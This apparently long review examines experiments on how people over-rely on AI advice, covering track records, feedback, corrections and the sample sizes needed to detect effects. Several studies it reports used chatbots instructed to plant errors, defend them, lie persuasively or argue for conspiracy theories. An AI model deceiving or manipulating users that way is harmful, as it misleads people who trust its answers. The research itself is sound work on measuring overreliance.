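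Accuracy went up because most of the advice was right. The gain on the right advice was 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points, and the loss on the wrong advice was 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 points. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored about 75%, better than any of the four groups.

Mishra and colleagues make the same point with a graph that plots how often people follow right advice against how often they reject wrong advice. If participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong, at least one of these rates would have risen without the other falling. Instead, for each point they gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice, close to the one-for-one loss expected if they had only agreed with the AI more often. The figures for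 wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice because each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, and the differences between the four groups in how people handled wrong advice could be due to chance.

Showing participants the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation.

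The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no clue to accuracy, which let them measure its effect on participants by itself. In many real systems, though, disagreement between the parts is a sign that the result is less reliable, so it would be sensible to trust a verdict more when the parts agree. The participants' failure to use disagreement is also harder to interpret, because using it wouldn't have helped them in this experiment.

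### Links and highlighting in AI search

The largest of these experiments, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), measured whether people trusted AI answers, not whether they followed them. The 4,927 participants, all American adults, read answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers kept the text of each answer the same and randomized what came with it. Participants rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

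Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the study was large enough to distinguish them clearly from zero. A general description of how AI search works, including its limitations, had no clear effect on either rating.

Within the group that saw references, Li and Aral randomized whether an answer came with its original links or a version that included a broken, irrelevant or invented link. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that even invalid references increase trust.

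That conclusion is somewhat broader than what the experiment tested. The researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer, so participants could have been responding to the good links that remained. They also left the answers on inflation and vaccines unchanged, because Google's original references for those already included invented ones. The experiment shows that a single bad link does little to reduce trust, but not how people would respond if every link were bad. Few readers would notice one bad link without clicking it, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a link.

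The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. Links make an answer look better supported, and they help people reject a wrong answer if the linked pages are accurate and people read them. Both effects can occur at once. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links made people less likely to follow Theta's wrong answers but raised their average confidence in their own final answers to those questions from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

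Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average and willingness to share by 0.18. Li and Aral interpret this to mean that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence.

The detailed results suggest that the orange lowered trust. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colours together barely changed it. No version had only green, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of signalling high confidence.

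Lower trust may have been justified, since the researchers used orange to highlight claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether people became more doubtful of the orange sentences in particular, which is the purpose of highlighting, or of everything in the answer.

### What logs show about people who check

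In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how people behaved while working with a chatbot. The 77 participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine as well as the chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include specific errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting how many of these errors remained in each participant's final work. For the rankings, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot.

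A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the logs into short segments, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low overreliance.

People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and they edited the text they pasted. When ranking survival items, they read the chatbot's answer and then completed the ranking themselves, while people who let more errors through went back to the chatbot for each item. In the trip-planning task, people who let more errors through pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who let fewer through pasted one to three times a minute.

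Some participants who relied heavily on the chatbot had doubts. Nine people followed a pattern of pausing, questioning the chatbot with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepting its answer. One participant recalled disagreeing until the chatbot "convinced me". They had checked in a sense, but with the same source that made the error, and it had been instructed not to back down.

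None of this shows that careful reading or editing prevents errors, because Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to a way of working. They point out that time pressure, motivation and expertise could all explain the patterns. Someone who knows a lot about space will probably edit the chatbot's ranking more and also make fewer mistakes, without the editing being the reason. Spotting an error could also lead to more editing, since a person has to edit the text to remove it.

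In the summary and travel tasks, the overreliance measure also partly reflects how much people pasted, because someone who pastes in a whole paragraph copies its errors too. None of the five patterns involved looking something up outside the chatbot, so the study can't show how much that would have helped.

### Telling people to check or to answer first

To find out whether checking itself reduces errors, researchers have to randomize who checks, or at least who is encouraged to. One approach is to force people to think before they can use the AI's advice, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions. Participants also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

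This result fits the cost-benefit account. Forcing people to wait makes it harder to accept the advice at once, but it doesn't make the advice easier to check. People who can't judge the advice may then rely more on their own opinion, whether or not that opinion is better.

The evidence on answering first is no more encouraging, since the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues found no clear effect on accuracy.

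In one of the experiments on wording, Liao and Sundar required some people to verify a health assistant's claims, but tested only false ones. In another, the randomly placed hedges on medical answers may have acted as a gentle reminder to check, but they didn't clearly help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

A simpler suggestion is to question the chatbot. Kim and colleagues tested this, without a control group, by having the 16 people in the think-aloud study try their questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Participants gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they went from wrong to right, and in two of those ChatGPT had corrected its own answer. Participants' confidence changed more often, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8.

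## Whether people keep relying on a chatbot after its errors are shown

Questioning a chatbot seldom exposes its mistakes, but users sometimes learn of them in other ways, such as from a doctor or a failed recipe. They may then trust the chatbot less, and they may also stop believing the false claim. These effects are separate, because someone can trust a chatbot less and still remember its claim as true, or reject the claim and keep asking the chatbot about other things.

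### A track record built in four conversations

Jones and colleagues ran experiments to measure how a chatbot's past mistakes affect people's trust in it. Participants discussed five questions with the chatbot. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the main outcome was how often participants switched to the chatbot's answer.

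The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, except in the last experiment, which used GPT-5. The researchers assigned it an answer, told it to persuade people of that answer, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew they would talk to an adviser who might not always be correct.

Some people would switch without any persuasion, because their first answer was a guess. Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a chance baseline. Someone with 0% confidence in their first answer might as well have tossed a coin, and would choose the other option half the time if asked again. Someone with 100% confidence would never choose it. If c is the person's confidence as a fraction between 0 and 1, then

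chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

At a confidence of 21%, this gives 0.79 / 2, or about 40%. No group answered twice without advice, so this calculated baseline is untested. People may well repeat a guess when asked again. If so, the true baseline is lower, and the chatbot had more influence than the comparison suggests.

### What feedback changes

Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with payment for right answers. In Experiment 1, 123 people got feedback after each conversation but no such payment. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 people and no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant was unsure of. Average confidence on these questions was 21% in Experiment 1 and 23% in Experiment 2.

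| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer, with feedback (Experiment 1) | Switched to its answer, no feedback (Experiment 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in all four | 95% | 90% |
| Right in two | 80% | 88% |
| Right in none | 61% | 89% |

People who got feedback learned from the chatbot's record, but less than they could have. On two-option questions, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can choose the other option. Anyone who expected the record to continue would have kept their first answer. Yet 61% switched, clearly more than the baseline of about 40%.

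These participants had noticed the errors. They rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. They were much less sure why it was wrong, and thought honest mistakes were about as likely as someone having told it to mislead them.

The 61% does not measure overreliance, because it includes people who were correct to switch. The chatbot was right about half the time in the fifth conversation, whatever its record. When its advice was wrong, 96% switched after a perfect record and 71% after a mixed one. Across all three conditions, participants got 51% of the final questions right before the conversation and 47% after it.

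Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The chatbot persuaded 89% of people after being wrong four times out of four, and 90% after being right every time. Rates this high left little room for a good record to help, and with only 35 people in the always-wrong condition and 50 in the always-right one, a true difference of around 10 points could have gone unnoticed. But with feedback the difference was 34 points, and a direct comparison of the two experiments showed that the record mattered more in the one with feedback.

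### Talking people out of answers they are sure of

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was overreliance, and the chance baseline was only about 3%.

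Half of the participants had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint with no reasons.

| | Switched to the wrong answer, chatbot always right before | Switched to the wrong answer, chatbot always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

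In conversations with feedback, a bad record cut the chatbot's success rate from 67% to 21%. Without feedback, the chatbot with the bad record succeeded more often than the one with the good record (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the group of about 50 people, 21% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, on the advice of a chatbot that had been wrong every time. That rate was not clearly above the 3% baseline statistically, but with so few people, this doesn't show that the chatbot had lost its influence.

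Feedback also made some people easier to mislead. When the chatbot had got its first four answers right, 67% of people with feedback accepted its wrong fifth answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but four questions are a very short record. Four rounds of feedback can expose a chatbot that is always wrong, but one that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting all four right and looking perfect.

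### Why people didn't find out for themselves

Jones and colleagues had expected people to recognize a bad adviser even without feedback, because earlier studies of human advisers had found this. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people received advice about the years of historical events. Anyone with a rough idea of the period would see that an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is unreliable. Bad advice is much harder to recognize when there are only two options, and a chatbot can also give a plausible explanation for the wrong one.

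People often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them on things they feel sure about, and the design removed this clue too. In the first four conversations, participants discussed two questions that they had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. The always-right chatbot agreed with them on the first pair and disagreed on the second, while the always-wrong chatbot did the reverse. Either way, participants without feedback saw the chatbot agree twice and disagree twice.

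This arrangement makes the comparison fair, but it probably makes bad advisers harder to spot than they are in many real situations. Someone who knows a subject well is usually right when they feel confident, so a chatbot that is often wrong about it will contradict them more often than a reliable one would. Such disagreement would have been a weak clue on these questions anyway, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

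Participants resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right chatbot persuaded participants in 83% of the cases where it disagreed with them, and the always-wrong one in 53%. At the end, participants also estimated that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors. But neither affected how often they followed its final advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

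That kind of resistance depends on already having a firm opinion. In an analysis of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the chatbot was about 17 points more persuasive when right than when wrong if participants started with 90% confidence, but only about 1 point more persuasive if they started with 50%. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are least able to notice an error.

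### Hints and human advisers

A chatbot's track record may affect how much people rely on it because they form a relationship with it over several conversations and come to trust it as they would a person. Or they may simply learn how often its answers are right. A one-line hint can't build a relationship, so if a track record matters about as much for hints as for chatbot conversations, the second, simpler explanation is probably enough.

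Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%). The gap in persuasion between good and bad records was also larger in conversation, at 46 percentage points compared with 19 for hints. But a good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 8 in conversation and 5 for hints, and the analysis found no clear difference between these two effects. The main results therefore fit the simpler explanation that the gap was smaller for hints because they were less persuasive to begin with. People's confidence ratings, however, gave some sign that the record had a larger effect in conversation.

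In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared the chatbot with human advisers. Of the 386 participants, 263 made the decisions and 123 acted as advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All decision-makers got feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Participants were about 90% confident in their first answer to the final question.

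| Adviser | Switched to its answer, adviser always right before | Switched to its answer, adviser right half the time before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference, but the human adviser's made no clear difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers couldn't benefit from being right because they often didn't know enough to explain why. Even when arguing for a right answer, the human advisers made false statements, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

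These advisers were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert. A preference for machines is unlikely to explain the result. Jones and colleagues told participants only that they would talk to an adviser, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. That belief didn't clearly affect how often they were persuaded. A more obvious difference is that the chatbot's messages were about four times as long.

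The adviser was right in about half of the final conversations. Among people with a chatbot adviser, 78% switched to its answer when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. People with a human adviser may have been better at telling good advice from bad, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether trust is only lost, or also earned

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the chatbot starts high and is lost rather than gained, though they had expected people to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. After a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, which was not clearly higher. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong chatbot's success rate in disagreements fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

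There is strong evidence that trust starts high, but weaker evidence that people don't gain trust. The 83% came mostly from conversations in which the chatbot was right, while it was wrong in about half of the final ones. Jones and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison, using only first conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right or wrong. In this comparison, its success rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and another version of it gave a less certain result.

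Experiment 3 also suggests that people trust a chatbot more after learning that it has been right. People with feedback accepted a wrong answer from an otherwise always-right chatbot more often than people without feedback (67% against 38%), and a rough calculation suggests that this gap is too large to be due to chance. On questions where people were unsure, the chatbot persuaded nearly everyone from the start, so feedback could make little difference. When people had a firm answer of their own, learning that the chatbot had been right seems to have made them more willing to give up that answer.

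### How far these results reach

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Those in Experiment 4 were American adults who took part online, and that experiment had no condition without feedback. No participants earned money for right answers.

Each person had five conversations in one session, and in Experiment 1 these lasted little more than a minute on average. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have noticed many of its mistakes, or may have got used to accepting what it writes. Feedback in the experiments was either completely reliable or absent, whereas in ordinary life it often comes late and is hard to interpret. If someone follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down, the advice may not have been the reason.

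Another limitation is that the chatbot had instructions never to change the answer it was arguing for. It gave in anyway in 4% of conversations, nearly always when it was arguing for something false. When it initially disagreed with the participant, it persuaded 71% of people if it held firm and 8% if it gave in. A chatbot that readily admits mistakes would probably mislead fewer of the people who object, but this wouldn't help people who don't object.

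### The prediction that people abandon a machine that errs

In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1, a chatbot that had been wrong in two of four conversations still persuaded 80% of people on a question they were unsure about. In contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's research on algorithm aversion suggests that people stop relying on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes.

The two findings are compatible. Algorithm aversion is a problem because people reject an algorithm that would do better than the alternative, but rejecting a chatbot that is always wrong would have been the right decision. Participants in the 2015 experiments also saw forecasts, whereas a chatbot can make a new argument each time. People may judge that argument on its merits and pay less attention to the chatbot's record.

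An experiment in which the AI gave no arguments found a more lasting loss of trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result.

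The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. For one group, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had a confidence of 70% to 100%, before the AI went back to normal for the remaining 45. People in this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw the confident errors. They were also worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% correct, against 89%).

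In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. A single one had no clear effect, but three were enough to lower people's bets. They reported results separately for the period up to question 40 and the period after it:

| | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
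| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confident errors | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| Five confident errors | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |

After the AI made five confident errors, people almost relearned how to interpret its confidence, but their bets on it did not recover, which cost them money. When the confident errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, people also lowered their bets on the other subject, by a little over half as much.

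Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether it was right. Someone who had lost all trust in the AI could have bet the full 10 cents that it was wrong. The lower bets may therefore mean that people had become less sure they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment took about seven minutes on average, so the recovery was slow only relative to a session of that length.

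People's reports about their own use are more mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people's experiences with false or invented chatbot answers, 49% said these had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had never heard of the problem and seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's own example. Others said they trusted chatbots less when more was at stake. These responses do not measure how often people followed wrong advice.

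### Whether people go on believing the false claim

Suppose a news report says that a warehouse fire was arson, and a later report retracts this. Some readers will remember the correction and still find the fire suspicious. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, test the explanation that people base their later judgments on a mental model of what happened, which a correction only partly updates. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites reviews which found that even detailed corrections rarely remove all of the influence.

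The false claims in that research mostly came from sources other than AI. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, on what happens when a chatbot is the source. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

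Everyone who had heard the case for the theory then got a correction. They first read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, and confirmed that they understood. In a second conversation, a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in the earlier transcript. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, the chemicals that aircraft supposedly release. This rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

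The average changes were smaller. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The second had 814 and used the standard version.

| | Change in belief after the case for the theory | Change from the start after the correction | Change in people who heard only the case against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
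| Second experiment | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the falsehoods, because belief ended up lower than it started. But the starting level is an easy standard to meet, because participants began with a theory that was nearly always false and the correction gave them new information against it. People who heard only the case against the theory ended up about 6 points lower in the first experiment and 10 points lower in the second than people whom the chatbot had misled and then corrected.

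This gap is consistent with the continued influence effect but doesn't prove it. The correction may have been the weaker argument, because it focused on the false claims in one conversation, while the case against the theory was a full attempt to persuade.

The circumstances also favoured the correction. It came straight after the false claims and addressed them one at a time, and participants had just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them. They may have lowered their ratings partly because they could now tell which answer the researchers considered right. Everyone who had been misled received the correction, so there was no comparison group without it. Few people who get a false answer at home will ever receive a point-by-point rebuttal.

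Correcting false statements may also not be enough when a chatbot misleads people with true ones. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate information. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 5.9% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment. Belief still rose by about 4.6 points, less than half as much as before. The chatbot could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

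Few experiments seem to have corrected an AI's false claims and then tested people again days or weeks later. Costello and colleagues last measured belief right after the correction, and Jones and colleagues measured it only right after each conversation. The trial of personal advice followed people for two to three weeks, but with harmful replies filtered out.

Some evidence suggests that uncorrected falsehoods can persist for at least a week. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment on witness interviews in which people had 36.4% of the possible false memories right after talking to a generative chatbot and 36.8% a week later. In the control group, who hadn't talked to it, the figure rose from 10.8% to 20.4% over the same week, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 points to 16.

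Some evidence suggests that a correction can last. In earlier work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. People already held those beliefs, though, and it isn't clear whether a correction works as well, or for as long, when the belief came from an AI.

Lower trust in AI doesn't necessarily protect people from a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a warning and a correction, using a misleading article instead of a conversation. Before reading the article, some participants got a warning that AI is an unreliable source. Others learned afterwards that the article was misleading, and some got both messages. The warning reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not clearly reduce the article's influence on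 their reasoning. The correction did reduce that influence, although its effect was not clearly different from the warning's. The combination worked best, so a warning may help when a specific correction follows it.

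## How many participants it takes to find a small effect

Many comparisons in these experiments, including the one between a warning and a correction, showed no clear difference. In some cases, there may have been almost no difference to find. In others, the experiment had too few participants to detect a difference large enough to matter in practice.

A small difference can matter when many people use the same chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a million pieces of advice, and 50,000 of them (5%) are wrong. If a new tone raises the share of wrong advice that people follow from 20% to 22%, they follow 1,000 more wrong pieces of advice. They might also follow more of the 950,000 correct pieces, and a two-point rise there would mean 19,000 more. A designer who wants to know both effects needs an experiment that can detect a difference of two percentage points.

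### From two percentages to a sample size

Imagine an experiment that gives everyone one piece of wrong advice, half of them in the old tone and half in the new one. Even if the tone has no effect, the follow rates of the two groups will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. For two groups of n people with follow rates p₁ and p₂:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

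For rates of 20% and 22%, the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2-point effect.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would still be too small for a reliable test. Estimates land above and below the truth equally often, so half of all such experiments would miss it. To find the effect 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of estimates land above a point 0.84 standard errors below the truth. The total is 2.8 standard errors, so the experiment needs

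0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.3316 / n)

which gives n = 2.8² × 0.3316 / 0.02², or about 6,500 people in each group and 13,000 altogether.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of an experiment whose size is already fixed. If 20% of the people in one group follow the wrong advice, the smallest increases that an experiment would find 80% of the time are:

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect (percentage points) |
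| --- | --- |
| 100 | 18 |
| 500 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 6,500 | 2.0 |
| 25,500 | 1.0 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Researchers plant errors to get enough wrong advice to study. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would have to give about 260,000 pieces of advice to produce 13,000 wrong ones on its own.

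### Differences between groups take far more people

The designer may also want to know whether the new tone misleads some people more than others. Suppose it raises the follow rate for wrong advice by three points among older people and by one point among younger people. The average effect is still two points, and the effects in the two groups also differ by two points. A difference between groups in the size of an effect is called an interaction.

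Detecting an equally small difference between the effects on older and younger participants takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. If half of the participants are older and half younger, researchers estimate each group's effect from half of the sample, which doubles the variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. The standard error is then twice as large, and halving it takes four times as many people, or about 52,000.

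Interactions are often smaller than the average effect. If the tone adds 2.5 points in one group and 1.5 in the other, the difference is one point, half the average effect. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample again, to sixteen times the original total, or about 208,000 people. Unequal groups also require more participants. If only 10% of participants belong to one group, detecting even a two-point difference takes about 11 times the original total.

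In the experiments on saying "I don't know", Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when they had AI. The standard errors for this interaction were 3.4, 4.2 and 4.3 points in the three experiments that tested it, so the minimum detectable effects were roughly 10 to 12 points. Without AI, money raised the rate of "I don't know" by only 4 to 9 points. Even if AI had removed the effect of money completely, Studies 2 and 4 would probably have missed the interaction, and Study 3 would have had only a slightly better than even chance of finding it.

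Combining the three experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an interaction of about −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 2. Weighted the same way, the average effect of money without AI was 5.6 points. So the conclusion that AI and money acted largely independently may be right, but AI could also have weakened the effect of money a good deal.

In Study 4, money had nearly the same effect among people with AI (6.0 points) as among people without it (4.8 points), but only the first effect was significant. This is because almost nobody with AI said "I don't know", and percentages close to zero vary less from sample to sample.

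### How precise is the personalisation result?

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.2 to 8 percentage points, or between 2 and 80 more people in every thousand.

Of the 2,190 people who completed both sessions, about 243 were in each of the nine conditions. The chatbot gave advice with personal information in four conditions and without it in another four, which makes about 970 people on each side. The standard error is therefore

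√[(0.736 × 0.264 + 0.777 × 0.223) / 970] ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. This gives an interval of 0.3 to 7.9 points, almost the same as the published one. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 5.4 points, which is larger than the 4.1 points the trial found. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power analysis and based the sample size on similar studies.

The trial tested every combination of the three settings in the chatbot's instructions, so all of the roughly 1,950 people who got advice counted towards the test of each setting. This design doesn't help much with detecting interactions between the settings, such as whether personal information matters more when the advice is specific. The minimum detectable effect for interactions is about 11 points, so the trial's failure to find any is only weak evidence that there are none.

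When an experiment has low power, its significant results tend to be exaggerated. Suppose personal information really raises the rate of following advice by two points. With a standard error of 1.9, an estimate is significant only if it is above about 3.8 points. Most experiments of this size would miss the effect, and any that found it would report an increase nearly twice as large as the true one, or larger. The table shows what would happen if researchers repeated a trial of this size many times:

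| True effect (points) | Chance of finding a significant increase | Average estimate when significant (points) | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 4.7 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 18% | 4.9 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 54% | 5.4 | 1.4 times |
| 5.4 | 80% | 6.1 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 98% | 8.1 | Almost none |

The true effect could be larger than 4.1 points. But personal information was the only one of the three settings with a clear effect, and the paper's abstract singles it out. Picking out the significant result from several produces exaggerated estimates. With three settings, there is also a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one will look significant when none has any effect.

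Luettgau and colleagues suggest that 4.1 points may be a lower bound, because commercial chatbots can draw on far more information about their users. That could well make personalisation more powerful. But the trial's estimate may be too high, so it's risky to treat it as a minimum.

### A five-day trial of personalised chatbots

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial at Google DeepMind that supports a different conclusion. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no personal information, another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in. Afterwards, the AI suggested new uses for a household item, some of which were impossible. Accepting an impossible suggestion counted as overreliance.

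In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people who had used the personalised versions didn't clearly accept more impossible suggestions than the control group. The differences were 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual people vary), but the researchers had designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30. When about 75% of people say they followed some advice, one standard deviation is about 43 percentage points, so 0.30 standard deviations is about 13 points. The 4.1-point increase in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues is only about 0.10 standard deviations. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so its result is only weak evidence against one.

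Its results on taking advice are a stronger challenge. After the first session, people with the personalised versions reported taking less of the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed for the version based on the questionnaire. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to remember at the first session, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. This analysis was exploratory and one of many, but it makes it harder to assume that personalisation always leads people to follow more advice.

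### When 50 people are enough

A small experiment can find a large effect. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues divided 420 people into eight groups of 39 to 61. When people got feedback, the chatbot talked 67% of them out of a correct answer if it had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. With about 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 25, so the 46-point gap is easy to find.

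Jones and colleagues also wanted to know whether feedback increased the effect of the chatbot's record more in conversations than with one-line hints, but the same experiment left this question open. In conversations, the gap between good and bad records was 46 points with feedback and −10 without, a difference of 56. With hints, the gaps were 19 and 3 points, a difference of 16. The answer depends on the 40-point difference between 56 and 16, which is called a three-way interaction because it involves feedback, the chatbot's record and the type of advice.

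By a rough calculation, the 40-point figure has a standard error of 16 points, which includes chance variation from all eight groups, so it looks clearly different from zero in percentage points. The preregistered test used odds instead, and its result was far from significant (p = 0.31). On the odds scale, the estimated boost from feedback was three times as large in conversations as with hints, but the data would fit anything from about a third as large to 25 times as large.

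The two scales give different results because hints persuaded so few people. A fall from 25% to 6% is only 19 percentage points, but it cuts the odds to about a fifth. If the true interaction on the odds scale is as large as the estimate, finding it with 80% power would take about 3,200 people, nearly eight times as many as took part.

Jones and colleagues planned their sample sizes by simulation. They generated many artificial datasets with an assumed effect and counted how often the planned analysis found it. For the third experiment, they also dropped the chatbot that was right half the time, to keep enough people in the remaining groups. The weak point of any such plan is the assumed effect, which here came from pilot data. Pilot studies are small and can exaggerate an effect, in which case the main experiment will have too few participants to reliably detect the true one.

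### What 77,000 participants buy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 British adults, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. A chatbot tried to persuade each person of a political position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, the issue, the use of personal information and which of eight sets of persuasion instructions the chatbot received.

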